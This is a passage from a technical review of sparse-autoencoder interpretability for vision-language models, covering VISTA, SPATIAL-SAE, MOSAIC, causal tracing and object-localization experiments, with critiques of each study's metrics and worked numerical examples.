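At each of the 26 layers, they measured how well the SAE reconstructed the 256 image tokens and how many features were active. Next, they removed features that were active on more than 5% of the images or more than 0.5% of the text data, since these are often hard to interpret. They took the three strongest remaining features in the image and asked GPT-4o whether any of their descriptions clearly matched something in the picture.

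All three measures levelled off around layer 18. In earlier layers, the SAE reconstructed image tokens poorly, used many features for each one and rarely found a matching description. From about layer 18 on, it needed only a few text features for each token. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that image tokens fit the language model's middle and later layers better than its early ones.

Two qualifications matter for heatmaps. The reconstruction error isn't divided by vector length, and image token vectors tend to be much longer than text token vectors, so length could explain part of the poor fit in early layers, though length alone wouldn't explain why matching descriptions also became more common. Also, a description counted as a match if the thing it described was anywhere in the picture, so a "cat" feature that fired on the wall counted as a success if the picture also contained a cat.

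A finding by Krojer and colleagues in *LatentLens* may explain the late fit. Image tokens in early layers most resembled text vectors from middle layers, roughly layers 8 to 16. An SAE trained on text at layer 2 might therefore be the wrong dictionary for image tokens at that layer. This is a guess, but applying a middle-layer SAE to image tokens in early layers would test it.

### VISTA: training image tokens to fit a text SAE

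*Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes a way to make image tokens fit from the start. The method, VISTA, keeps the vision encoder, the language model and the SAEs fixed, and trains only a linear projector. To the usual loss for predicting text, it adds the SAE's reconstruction error on the image tokens:

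$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{l \in M} \lVert \mathrm{SAE}_l(e^l) - e^l \rVert_2^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CE}} + \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SAE}}$$

Here e is an image token's vector at layer l, M is the set of layers where the loss applies (the first five in the main experiments), and the CE term is the usual loss. If a text SAE rebuilds the vector (2, 0.3) as (2, 0), the added error is 0.09. The projector can reduce this error by producing vectors that text features describe well.

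This loss includes no information about objects, bounding boxes or patches, so it would be just as low if a cat's token were a perfect combination of text features for "bridge". Only the usual loss, which requires correct answers, pushes the projector toward the right features. Fitting tokens to text features also encourages the projector to discard visual details that those features can't express, and no heatmap from the text SAE could show what it discarded.

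With the loss, image tokens fitted the text SAEs from the first layer. With a DINOv2 encoder and Gemma-2-2B, the share of images with a matching description roughly tripled, averaged over layers. This share was almost as high for drawings, paintings and other unfamiliar kinds of images (0.58) as for the usual ones (0.63). The loss lowered accuracy on GQA, a set of questions about images, from 43.5% to 42.1% with Gemma-2-2B but raised it from 41.0% to 51.6% with LLaMA-3.1-8B.

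In the experiments without the added loss, image tokens again came to fit the SAEs in the later layers of two Gemma models, but they never did in LLaMA-3.1-8B. The change that Venhoff and colleagues found around layer 18 is therefore not a general property of language models.

Unlike Venhoff and colleagues, the VISTA researchers also tested whether features activate where the matching object appears in the image. For 380 COCO photographs, they took the three strongest features at each layer and recorded the token where each was most active. A language model compared the features' published descriptions with the objects in the photograph and discarded features that matched none. The localization score is the share of the remaining tokens that fell inside the matching object's bounding box.

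| Vision encoder | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | LLaMA-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.201 | 0.642 | 0.261 |
| I-JEPA | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.770 |
| DINOv2 | 0.927 | 0.918 | 0.913 |

I-JEPA, like DINOv2, learns from images without captions. *Interpretability Transfer from Language to Vision via Sparse Autoencoders* attributes the differences to how the encoders learn. CLIP is trained to match a whole image with a whole caption, which doesn't reward keeping each patch's content separate, while part of DINOv2's training does reward this.

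A token chosen at random would score the share of the image that the box covers. The paper reports neither this chance level nor the size of the boxes. If the boxes covered 20% of the image on average, CLIP's 0.201 with Gemma-2-2B would be no better than chance. If they covered 50%, that score would be far below chance, and the features would tend to activate outside the object. The encoder ranking is still informative if the boxes are similar in size across encoders, and DINOv2's 0.927 would be hard to reach by chance unless the objects nearly filled the images.

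However, the boxes may not be similar. The filter keeps only features that match an object, so each encoder may be scored on different photographs and objects. An encoder whose strongest features tend to match large objects would have an advantage. Reporting each encoder's average box size and the score of a token at the centre of the image would address both problems.

The score also uses only one token per feature. A feature gets the maximum score whether it fires on the whole cat, on a single whisker, or most strongly on the cat but also all over the sofa.

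### Removing and replacing objects

VISTA then tested whether changing the tokens over an object changes the model's description of it. In each of 100 COCO photographs, the researchers selected the patches inside the box of an object that covered 2–30% of the image. To remove a cat, for example, they subtracted 10 times the text SAE's "cat" direction from those patches' tokens in the first few layers. To replace it with a dog, they added 10 times the "dog" direction.

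A language model scored the new description 0 if the change failed, 1 if the change succeeded but the description also contained invented details, and 2 if the change succeeded and the rest was accurate. The table gives the mean scores. The VISTA rows are for Gemma-2-2B.

| Method | Removal | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| VISTA with DINOv2 | 1.43 | 1.46 |
| The same without the added loss | 0.22 | 0.06 |
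| VISTA with I-JEPA | 0.41 | 0.81 |
| The same without the added loss | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| VISTA with CLIP | 0.40 | 0.18 |
| The same without the added loss | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Pach and colleagues' CLIP SAE, all tokens | 1.06 | 0.65 |
| PatchSAE on CLIP, chosen patches | 0.65 | 0.99 |

With DINOv2, 96 of the 100 removals worked, but in 49 of those the language model also invented details. When the researchers removed a cat from a couch, the model described a person in a white shirt and a red scarf. They suggest that subtracting a direction leaves a gap that the model fills with something plausible. Replacement gives the model something definite to describe, and 59 of the 100 replacements received full marks. Results were similar with the two larger language models.

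The paper reports improvements of 35% and 47% over the best methods that change the vision encoder's features. Those older methods used CLIP, while VISTA's best results used DINOv2, so the comparisons change both the method and the vision encoder. With CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, VISTA did worse than both older methods at both tasks. It also did worse than the same model without the added loss. The results therefore support the combination of VISTA and DINOv2, not the loss by itself.

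Without the loss, adding the "dog" direction had almost no effect on a model with the same DINOv2 encoder and language model. This suggests that the projector normally represents a dog in a different direction from the word. It agrees with "Line of Sight", which found that directions computed from class names couldn't change LLaVA-NeXT's descriptions.

Another possible explanation is that the added loss makes image tokens shorter, closer to the length of text tokens, so the same steering strength has more effect. Adding a vector of length 10 changes a vector of length 20 a great deal but barely turns one of length 200. The researchers used one strength throughout, so repeating the test with a strength proportional to each vector's length would separate the two explanations.

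The steering results show that a text feature can control what a vision-language model says about a region if the model was trained with the added loss. They can't establish whether an ordinary vision-language model uses the same feature.

### Why the two CLIP results differ

Neo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP, holds information about an object mainly in the tokens on and around it. In the VISTA experiments with CLIP and Gemma-2-2B, the strongest object features fired outside the object's bounding box about 80% of the time. Both results could be correct, because the experiments measured different things.

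Suppose a cat covers 40 tokens, each with the value 8 for a "cat" feature, and one token on the wall has the value 30. VISTA's score uses only the strongest activation, which is on the wall, so it records a miss. Replacing the cat's 40 tokens, as in Neo and colleagues' experiments, would remove 320 of the 350 units of activation and probably change the model's answer, because those tokens hold most of the information.

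Outlier tokens could cause this pattern, since their long vectors can produce high feature values in the background. In the VISTA experiments, only about 5 different tokens per image held the strongest activations across the layers with CLIP, compared with about 9 with DINOv2. This is consistent with a few long vectors repeatedly producing the strongest activations, but the researchers didn't check the vectors' lengths. Repeating the CLIP measurement without the outlier tokens would test this explanation.

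The models also differ. LLaVA-1.5 has a two-layer projector, and its language model was trained further on images. VISTA uses a linear projector and an unchanged language model, and its added loss alters what the projector learns. LLaVA-1.5 also takes a larger input and divides it into 576 tokens, compared with 256 in VISTA. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time between the two set-ups, so it is unclear how much each contributes.

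The language model matters, because replacing Gemma-2-2B with Gemma-2-9B raised CLIP's score from 0.201 to 0.642. CLIP's training on whole captions can't explain the difference, since the encoder stayed the same. Size alone doesn't explain it either, because LLaMA-3.1-8B is almost as large as Gemma-2-9B but scored only 0.261. Anyone relying on a text feature's location in a CLIP-based model therefore has to measure it in that model.

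## Broken-up activation maps and autoencoders that use neighbouring patches

A feature that represents a sofa should be active across the whole sofa, but activation maps often have holes in the middle of a uniform object. Mencattini and colleagues call this fragmentation. In the image encoders they discuss, several features may split one concept, so that different features represent neighbouring patches of the same object. Some holes come from how an SAE selects features and can appear even where the model's own activations hardly vary.

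### A sofa with holes

In this invented example, an SAE encodes a row of six patches that all show the same sofa. It uses TopK with k = 1, so it keeps only the highest value at each token.

| Patch | "Sofa" | "Woven fabric" | "Shadow" | Feature kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 1.2 | Sofa |
| 2 | 4.9 | 5.0 | 1.0 | Woven fabric |
| 3 | 5.1 | 4.8 | 1.5 | Sofa |
| 4 | 4.9 | 4.6 | 5.3 | Shadow |
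| 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 2.0 | Woven fabric |
| 6 | 5.0 | 4.9 | 1.1 | Sofa |

Before TopK, the "sofa" values range only from 4.8 to 5.1. Afterward, they are 5.0, 0, 5.1, 0, 0 and 5.0, because TopK keeps only the highest feature on each patch. A similar feature is slightly higher on patches 2 and 5, and a shadow feature is higher on patch 4. A fixed threshold that set every value below 4.95 to zero would leave the same holes in the "sofa" map, without any competition between features.

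With k = 2, "sofa" would be active on all six patches and "woven fabric" on every patch except patch 4. Larger values of k don't remove the problem, because features just below the cutoff are still set to zero. If the directions for "sofa" and "woven fabric" are nearly parallel, replacing one with the other barely changes the reconstruction, so training does little to make the SAE use the same feature on every patch.

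A researcher who finds a hole can check the feature's value before the cutoff. A value of 4.9 there means the selection step caused the hole. A value near zero means that the token lacks the concept or that the encoder has learned to represent this patch with another feature.

### Why the usual loss ignores neighbours

Mencattini and colleagues give two reasons to expect fragmentation. When an SAE can use only a few features per token, features for pieces of a concept may reconstruct the vectors better than a feature for the whole concept. The usual loss also implicitly makes an assumption about neighbouring patches.

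They find this assumption by reading the loss as a statement about probabilities. If the reconstruction errors follow a normal distribution, minimising the loss is the same as finding the most probable codes Z under a prior p(Z) proportional to exp(−λR(Z)), where R is the sparsity penalty. The penalty is a sum over tokens, so the prior is a product:

$$R(Z) = \sum_i R(z_i) \quad\Rightarrow\quad p(Z) = \prod_i p(z_i)$$

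Under this prior, the code of one patch gives no information about the code of the next. Three active patches in a block are just as likely as three scattered ones.

DINOv2's activations don't fit this assumption. A patch's neighbours predict its vector better than the same number of random patches from the same image do, and nearby patches are more similar than distant ones from the first layer to the last.

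The argument shows only that the loss does nothing to prevent holes, not that it causes them. The encoder applies the same function to every token, so neighbouring patches with similar vectors usually get similar codes. The assumption matters mainly where small differences decide which features pass the cutoff.

### SPATIAL-SAE

To replace the assumption, Mencattini and colleagues designed SPATIAL-SAE, which writes each patch's code as a smooth part s, shared with its neighbours, plus a local part r for details such as edges and small objects. Its loss has an extra term:

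$$\frac{\mu}{2}\Bigl[\sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\lVert s_i - s_j\rVert^2 \;+\; \kappa \lVert R\rVert^2 - \sum_{(i,j)} w_{ij}\lVert r_i - r_j\rVert^2\Bigr]$$

The sums run over pairs of neighbouring patches, w is the weight of a pair, and μ sets the strength of the whole term. R holds the local codes of all patches, and the constant κ keeps their part of the term from becoming negative. The first sum penalises differences between neighbours in the smooth part, while the last sum favours them in the local part. If "sofa" belongs to the smooth part and all weights are 1, the first sum is 102 for the broken map and 0.14 when the map's holes are filled with the values from before TopK.

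The encoder also uses the neighbours directly. For each patch, it uses attention to combine the neighbours' vectors, excluding the patch's own, into the smooth code. It then subtracts the smooth code's reconstruction from the patch's vector, and a second encoder turns the remainder into the local code. The smooth and local codes have separate features.

In this design, a smooth feature's value at a patch doesn't depend on that patch's own vector, so its heatmap is partly a prediction from the surrounding patches. If a remote control lies in the middle of a sofa, "sofa" could be active on the remote because of the patches around it. That might be harmless, but "chair" could also be active on the background between two chair legs for the same reason.

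Mencattini and colleagues first tested SPATIAL-SAE on synthetic data, for which they knew the true features and where each was active. They built each example on a 16 by 16 grid from smoothed random fields and small compact spots. For each of four ways to enforce sparsity, they compared 300 pairs of SAEs. The table gives the share of pairs in which SPATIAL-SAE did better.

| Sparsity method | Match with the true features | Fewer mixed concepts per feature | Active in the right places (F1) | Reconstruction |
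|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK (cutoff shared across a batch) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 87.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU (learned threshold) | 98.7% | 96.0% | 100% | 100% |

F1 combines the share of active positions that are correct with the share of correct positions that are active. Win rates don't show the size of an improvement, but in another experiment, adding the spatial penalty to the same two-part encoder raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points.

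For DINOv2, they used ADE20K, a set of photographs with detailed region labels. For each class, they found the feature whose map fitted best and divided its F1 by that of a linear classifier. With TopK, this score rose from 57.5 to 65.4. They also measured whether two patches from the same labelled region have more similar codes than two equally distant patches from different regions. This measure rose from 15.5 to 25.9. It is useful because blurring every map would also make patches from different regions more similar.

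SPATIAL-SAE reconstructed the vectors less accurately than the standard SAE, especially where they change quickly from patch to patch. The standard SAE's advantage in explained variance grew from 0.11 for the slowest changes across the image to 0.37 for the fastest. Mencattini and colleagues argue that the fast changes contain little of the conceptual content. That is plausible for grass and ceilings but less so for lamp posts or printed words, which a vision-language model may need to answer a question. Their experiments on real images used only DINOv2, so they don't show whether a language model could still use the reconstructed vectors.

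### Clusters as stand-ins for objects

Liao, Yang and Wei (2026), in *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, brought the idea to a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Instead of linking adjacent patches, they divide each image into clusters that are meant to approximate objects. The distance between two patches is

$$d = d^A \cdot (d^S)^{\alpha}, \qquad \alpha = 0.02$$

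where the first factor is small if the patches attend strongly to each other, averaged over all layers, and the second is their distance on the grid. Both run from 0 to 1. With such a small exponent, a grid distance of 0.1 reduces the result by less than 5% compared with a distance of 1, so the clusters depend mostly on attention.

Two penalties then encourage features to follow the clusters:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{es}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_g s_j^g\Bigr)^2, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{gs}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g\sum_j s_j^g$$

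Here s is the square root of the number of patches in cluster g where feature j is active, N is the number of features, and G is the number of clusters. The exclusive penalty (es) discourages a feature from appearing in many clusters, and the group penalty (gs) favours using few features in each cluster.

Ignoring the constants, a feature that covers all four patches of one cluster has an exclusive penalty of 4 and a group penalty of 2. If the feature is instead active on one patch in each of four clusters, the penalties rise to 16 and 4. If two features each cover two patches of the first cluster, the exclusive penalty is still 4, but the group penalty is 2.83. Therefore, only the group penalty discourages the kind of split that broke up the sofa.

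The results from Liao and colleagues fit this arithmetic. They used IoU to measure both how well each active feature's map matches its best cluster and how similar the sets of active features are across patches in the same cluster.

| Penalties | Match with a cluster | Agreement within a cluster |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.524 | 0.199 |
| Exclusive | 0.568 | 0.080 |
| Group | 0.522 | 0.211 |
| Both | 0.555 | 0.153 |

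Agreement within a cluster measures fragmentation more directly, and the full method does worse on it than the standard SAE. Part of the drop could be harmless, because features active over the whole image raise agreement in every cluster, and the exclusive penalty would remove many of them. Still, these figures don't support the claim that the method makes features more consistent within an object.

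Liao and colleagues emphasise the other measure, which rose from 0.516 to 0.594 at layer 15. But they computed the test clusters the same way as the training clusters. The improvement shows that the penalties worked, but it would look the same even if the clusters approximated objects poorly. Object outlines drawn by people would make a fairer test.

They also use the clusters to choose the example images for labelling a feature. They rank images by the feature's average activation multiplied by its best IoU with a cluster. An image with an activation of 4 and an IoU of 0.8 scores 3.2, while one with an activation of 10 and an IoU of 0.2 scores 2. In one example, this favours a photograph in which the feature neatly covers some rice over one in which it is more active on a shelf of a similar colour. They regard the shelf as noise, but it could equally be evidence that the feature represents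 the colour, and the ranking would hide this from the labelling model.

The features' monosemanticity scores are mixed. Liao and colleagues computed them with SigLIP2 on example images chosen by this ranking, so this test isn't independent of the clusters either. At layer 15, the image score rose from 0.492 to 0.518 for features with both image and text meanings, but fell from 0.479 to 0.441 for features with only an image meaning. The share of features with only an image meaning also rose, from 27% to 58%. Averaging the scores of both types, weighted by their shares, gives a slight fall, from about 0.49 to 0.47. At layer 5, the same calculation gives a rise, from 0.51 to 0.54.

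### Small maps and weaker grounding

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Latent Influence*, adapted these penalties for MOSAIC, a method that traces a model's answers to its training examples. They trained SAEs with 8,192 features, 128 of them active per token, on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and on Gemma-4-E2B, a small model from Google. Their penalty measures the share of a region's tokens where a feature is active, so that large regions don't count for more than small ones:

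$$e_{jm} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|G_m|}\sum_{t \in G_m} q_{tj}^2}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{spatial}} = \lambda_{\mathrm{g}}\sum_{j,m} e_{jm} + \frac{\lambda_{\mathrm{e}}}{M}\sum_j\Bigl(\sum_m e_{jm}\Bigr)^2$$

The image has M regions, G is the set of tokens in region m, and q is 1 if TopK keeps feature j at token t and 0 otherwise. The two λ values set the strength of each part.

Yao and colleagues describe the resulting maps with two measures. A feature's *footprint* is the fraction of the image's tokens on which it is active. Its *contiguity* is the number of separate pieces in its map, divided by the average number for a random map of the same size. Lower values are better for both, and a contiguity below 1 means the map has fewer pieces than the random average. The table compares a standard SAE with the full method.

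| Images | Model | Footprint | Contiguity |
|---|---|---|---|
| VizWiz, photographs taken by blind people | Qwen | 0.312 → 0.083 | 0.641 → 0.548 |
| | Gemma | 0.665 → 0.143 | 0.302 → 0.202 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Qwen | 0.577 → 0.092 | 0.629 → 0.526 |
| | Gemma | 0.956 → 0.178 | 0.432 → 0.340 |
| GQA, everyday scenes with questions | Qwen | 0.688 → 0.120 | 0.603 → 0.481 |
| | Gemma | 0.769 → 0.246 | 0.652 → 0.261 |

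The maps became much smaller in all six cases. The main problem with the standard SAEs here seems to be that their features spread over most of the picture, not that otherwise good maps have holes.

Neither measure compares the map with an object. If the six sofa patches were the whole image, the broken map would have a footprint of 0.5. Its contiguity would be 1.5, because it has three pieces and three randomly chosen patches form two pieces on average. A complete map would score 1 on both measures. A map of only the left half of the sofa would score 0.5 on both, which counts as better than the complete map.

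In the most informative experiment, Yao and colleagues add the parts of MOSAIC separately. Besides the spatial penalty, the method has an alignment loss, which encourages the features of a phrase to match those of the image region it refers to. They use the model's own attention to choose that region.

They also tested whether the features affect the model's predictions. They switched a feature off on the image tokens where it was active and measured how much less likely the model was to predict the word most associated with that feature. They divided this change by the effect of switching off all features on the image, then subtracted the result for another feature with a similar number of active tokens. In the table, "grounding" is the average of this difference. "Similarity" is how much more alike a feature's active patches are than random sets of the same size, measured with DINOv2.

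| SAE for Qwen on VizWiz | Footprint | Similarity | Grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.312 | 0.0139 | 0.048 |
| With the spatial penalty | 0.120 | 0.0049 | 0.012 |
| With the alignment loss | 0.359 | 0.0191 | 0.039 |
| With both | 0.083 | 0.0214 | 0.084 |

The spatial penalty alone reduced the footprint by more than half, but grounding fell by three quarters and similarity by almost two thirds. From the heatmaps alone, a reader would probably have judged these features better than the originals. With both the spatial penalty and the alignment loss, the maps were smaller still and grounding was the highest of the four versions. Small maps therefore don't have to weaken a feature's effect, but the gain depends on using the alignment loss as well as the penalty.

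Yao and colleagues couldn't repeat the grounding test on Gemma at the layer they used, because Gemma's later layers reuse information that earlier ones computed. They found smaller footprints on Gemma, but therefore have no evidence of how its maps relate to particular words.

### Object masks in SegCompass

*SegCompass* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses object masks to train a system that outlines whatever an instruction describes. A language model first writes out its reasoning. An SAE with 65,536 features then encodes the image tokens, the instruction and the reasoning, and other networks turn the active features into heatmaps and masks.

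Lu and colleagues train the SAE on reconstruction and freeze it before training with the masks, so its feature directions can't adapt to the objects. The mask training does update the language model that supplies the SAE's inputs, so the SAE's activations can still change.

The system's heatmaps also differ from activation maps. The networks combine SAE features with ordinary vectors from the language model, then use the result to direct attention over the output of a separate image encoder. The training loss rewards heatmaps that match the masks, so an accurate heatmap shows that the whole system can find the object, but the SAE features may have contributed little. Lu and colleagues vary the training method, the image encoder and the reward in their ablations. Removing only the SAE features would test their contribution more directly.

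A better test of location is how often the most active image tokens cover the object. They did so markedly more often than random tokens, although the SAE had never been given a mask. This is evidence that strong SAE activations tend to lie on objects, but the test pools all the features, so it can't support a label for any one of them. Random tokens are also a weak baseline when objects tend to be near the centre.

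Lu and colleagues also report that batches with a lower SAE reconstruction error tend to have better masks. Difficult images could both raise the error and worsen the masks, so the correlation doesn't show that better features improve the masks.

### Evidence beyond compactness

A loss that penalises scattered maps will produce less scattered maps, whatever the features represent, so smaller footprints show that the optimisation worked and can't also count as evidence of grounding. In an extreme case, a "dog" feature active only on a single outlier token in the sky would have an unbroken footprint of 1/576 in LLaVA-1.5.

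Supporters of spatial penalties can reply that objects are continuous, so a method that assumes continuity uses a true fact about images, much as a sparse code uses the fact that most concepts are absent from most patches. The synthetic experiments also compare the features with known answers, so a compact but wrong map scores lower.

This reply is a good defence of SPATIAL-SAE as a way to find features, but it is less convincing as evidence about what any particular map means. Mencattini and colleagues deliberately didn't generate their synthetic data from the exact model behind their loss, but they built it from smooth areas and local spots, the same division their SAE uses. Some visual concepts are scattered, such as the leaves on a lawn or the bars of a fence. Adding such concepts to the data would show whether the SAE still finds them or merges them with the areas between them.

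On real images, scores against human-drawn outlines are still informative, because a compact map in the wrong place gets no credit. The comparison needs one more baseline, a standard SAE with maps smoothed after training. If this baseline reaches the same F1, the new loss has smoothed the maps more than it has improved the learned features.

Comparisons with random regions of the same size also remain useful if they include similar features. Yao and colleagues scored similarity only for features with a footprint below 25%. For Gemma on VizWiz, that was 5% of the standard SAE's active features and 96% of MOSAIC's. The scores of 0.0130 for the standard SAE and 0.0233 for MOSAIC therefore cover a small, unusual group of the first model's active features and almost all of the second's.

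Researchers should check reconstruction on small objects and text, where smoothing is most likely to lose information, and compare the model's answers with and without the SAE. Yao and colleagues found only small changes in task performance at their chosen layers. But when they moved Gemma's SAE from layer 19 to layer 12, accuracy on GQA fell from 58.7% to 33.2%, so results at one layer may not hold at another.

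Tests that change the image, such as greying out an object, also do not depend on the penalty. Tracing the evidence in SPATIAL-SAE has to include the neighbouring tokens, because they supply the smooth part of the code.

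## Changing a feature in one region and watching the answer

A feature's map can be compact and fall on the right object even if the model doesn't use the feature. To find the effect region, a researcher changes the feature while the model runs and records which answers change. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats SAE features in general as hypotheses that need to be tested with controlled experiments.

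### One feature, a few tokens and two logits

Zhang and colleagues put their single-feature test into a formula. If u is the list of logits in the normal run and û the list after zeroing the feature at one token, the difference d between the model's answer c and a rival answer b, and the feature's influence I, are

$$d(u) = u_c - u_b, \qquad I = d(\hat u) - d(u)$$

In the earlier example, zeroing the feature lowered the lead of "cat" over "dog" from 4 to 1, so I is −3. A negative value means the feature supported the answer.

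Testing every active feature at every image token would take 147,456 runs for a single question. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate the influence from the gradient:

$$I \approx \left(\frac{\partial d}{\partial z}\right)^{\top}(\hat z - z)$$

Here z and ẑ are the feature values before and after the change. One forward and one backward pass give the gradient for every feature at every token.

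The estimate is exact only if d changes linearly with the feature's value z. Suppose d(z) = 1 + 4z/(z + 2), which levels off as z grows. At z = 6 the difference is 4, and at z = 0 it is 1, so the true influence is −3. The slope at z = 6 is only 0.125, so the estimate is 0.125 × (0 − 6) = −0.75. Averaging the slopes at z = 1, 3 and 5 gives −2.7, which is much closer. The gradient is useful for choosing candidates, but real runs should confirm them and include a few features that the gradient ranks low.

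Testing single tokens can also miss the effect of a feature that fires on many tokens. If "cat" is active on 60 tokens and the model needs only a few of them, zeroing the feature on any one token changes nothing. The researcher should also zero the feature over the whole region at once.

Zeroing a feature has no effect on tokens where it is already inactive, so zeroing it on a bare patch of sofa is not an informative control. A fairer control subtracts from the sofa tokens the same vectors that zeroing removed from the cat tokens (the feature's value on each cat token times the feature's direction). The table gives invented results for two questions about the cat photograph.

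| Change | "What animal is this?" (cat minus dog) | "What is in the corner?" (basket minus box) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.0 |
| "Cat" zeroed on the cat | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| The same vectors subtracted on the sofa | 3.8 | 2.9 |
| An equally active "fur" feature zeroed on the cat | 3.5 | 3.0 |

With these numbers, the effect region would be on the cat. If the sofa control had also lowered the first difference to 1, it wouldn't matter where the feature was changed, and the experiment would show only that the feature's direction affects the answer.

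Zhang and colleagues examined a case in which LLaVA-NeXT was shown a map and wrongly answered "yes" to a question about Bolivia. They compared the logits for "yes" and "no" to estimate what influenced the answer. The most influential image features were mostly active on the map's legend and country names, and the word "Bolivia" contributed most in the question. They concluded that the model had located the right parts of the map but relied on prior knowledge about Bolivia. When they set a feature for the word "Barcelona" on street signs to a high value, the model gave a more cautious answer that referred to the map.

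This is one example, and the last step doesn't test the explanation, because the researchers changed a feature that the attribution hadn't picked out. Zeroing the features it had picked out would have been a more direct test.

### Restoring one token at a time

Causal tracing works in the opposite direction. The researcher damages the whole image, restores one part of the model's activations from a clean run, and measures how much of the original output returns. *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability* (Palit, Pandey and colleagues, 2023) adapted this method from text models to BLIP, an early vision-language model.

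Li, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Tracing of Object Representations in Large Vision Language Models*, added noise to 500 COCO photographs and asked LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen-VL-Chat whether a given object was in the picture. They then restored one group of tokens at one layer at a time. They used the image tokens before the object in the sequence as a control. In roughly the first ten layers, the effect came mainly from restoring the image tokens, and from about layer 18 it came from restoring the last token of the prompt. This fits the signs in "Line of Sight" that later layers make little use of the image tokens.

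Every question was about an object in the photograph, so the right answer was always "yes". Restoring a vector that makes the model favour "yes" in general would look the same as restoring its ability to see the object. Questions about absent objects would distinguish these two effects.

Kumar S, Bhatt and Singh (2026), in *Where To Look?*, applied causal tracing to vision encoders and asked whether the influential tokens lie on the object. For layer l and token t, they computed

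$$\Gamma_{l,t} = \frac{s_{\mathrm{patch}} - s_{\mathrm{corr}}}{s_{\mathrm{clean}} - s_{\mathrm{corr}}}$$

In their CLIP experiment, s is the similarity between the image and a phrase such as "the lady with the blue shirt". If damage lowers s from 0.30 to 0.20 and restoring one token raises it to 0.25, Γ is 0.5. They then correlated Γ with the IoU between the token's patch and a box around the described object.

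Across 100 samples, the correlation in CLIP was 0.062. In six vision-language models, it ranged from −0.02 to 0.09, depending on the model and on whether the image was degraded by noise or blur. Kumar S and colleagues conclude that a token can matter a lot to the output without lying on the object in question.

IoU is a poor measure of whether one patch belongs to an object. A 14-pixel patch wholly inside a 140-pixel box has an IoU of 14²/140², or 0.01, the highest possible for those sizes. Within one image, all patches wholly inside the box get the same score, so the correlation mostly reflects whether a patch is inside the box. Across images, it also depends on the size of the box. Kumar S and colleagues cite a token with a Γ of 0.718 and an IoU of only 0.049 as a mismatch, but any patch wholly inside a box with the area of 20 patches would have an IoU of 0.05.

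The correlation also stays low if only a few tokens matter, even when they are all inside the box. If the box covers 64 of 256 patches and only three tokens have any influence, all equally strong and inside the box, the correlation is 0.19. With just one such token, it is 0.11. A value of 0.06 is lower than both, but it is much weaker evidence of a mismatch between the box and the influential tokens than it seems.

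Kumar S and colleagues have better evidence in the highly ranked tokens that didn't overlap the box. A clearer summary would compare the share of the most influential tokens that lie inside the box with the share of the image the box covers. Checking the lengths of the tokens outside the box would also help, since outlier tokens are obvious candidates.

### Finding an object and knowing where it stands

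Replacing all of an object's tokens is a coarser test than zeroing one feature, but it shows what the model depends on from that part of the image. In *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision–Language Models*, Schaumlöffel, Vilas and Roig (2026) replaced these tokens with an average image token in LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5-8B. The table shows InternVL's success at drawing a box around an object and at naming it.

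| Tokens replaced in InternVL | Box | Name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Object, shrunk by one token on each side | 72.4% | 81.9% |
| Object | 11.3% | 33.2% |
| 16% with the highest integrated gradients | 16.2% | 71.0% |
| 16% at random | 70.5% | 83.0% |
| Unusually long tokens | 72.6% | 83.4% |

They also tried extending the object by copying random tokens from inside it over the ring of tokens around it. The predicted box grew by about one token on each side, or about two with two rings. This is better evidence about location than any removal, because damage can spoil an answer in many ways but is unlikely to enlarge a box by the right amount. A researcher could repeat the test with a single feature by adding the "cat" feature to the ring and checking whether the box grows.

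Schaumlöffel and colleagues argue from these results that an object's tokens mark its extent regardless of how they are arranged. Shuffling the tokens inside the object left the smaller LLaVA-1.5's success rate at 35.3%, which supports their claim for that model. But shuffling lowered InternVL's rate from 72.6% to 37.7%, so arrangement matters there.

Replacing the object's tokens lowered InternVL's box success by 36.4 percentage points when done only in the small version of the whole picture, by 9.7 when done only in the tiles, and by 61.4 when done in both. Zeroing a feature in only one of these views may therefore understate its effect.

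In *Grounding Isn't Knowing*, Liu and colleagues asked whether a model must locate two objects precisely to identify their spatial relation. They used 614 photographs in which a target object is left of, right of, in front of or behind a reference object. The model drew a box around each object and chose the relation from four options. The table adds the relation answers to the earlier results for Qwen2.5-VL, in which an average token replaced the tokens of one object.

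| Tokens replaced | Target: box | Target: relation | Reference: box | Reference: relation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.5% | 96.1% | 86.6% | 96.1% |
| Object, shrunk by one token | 84.6% | 95.9% | 88.6% | 96.4% |
| Object | 19.6% | 94.8% | 25.6% | 95.8% |
| Object, grown by one token | 2.6% | 89.7% | 4.3% | 92.8% |

Replacing the target's own tokens sharply lowered its box score but lowered the relation score by only 1.3 points. Replacing the grown selection lowered the relation score by 6.4 points, compared with 1.6 for the same number of random tokens. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model needs a rough layout of the scene to identify relations, but not exact boundaries. The box results are consistent with this, because the box score averages success at IoU thresholds of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, so a box in roughly the right place can still fail.

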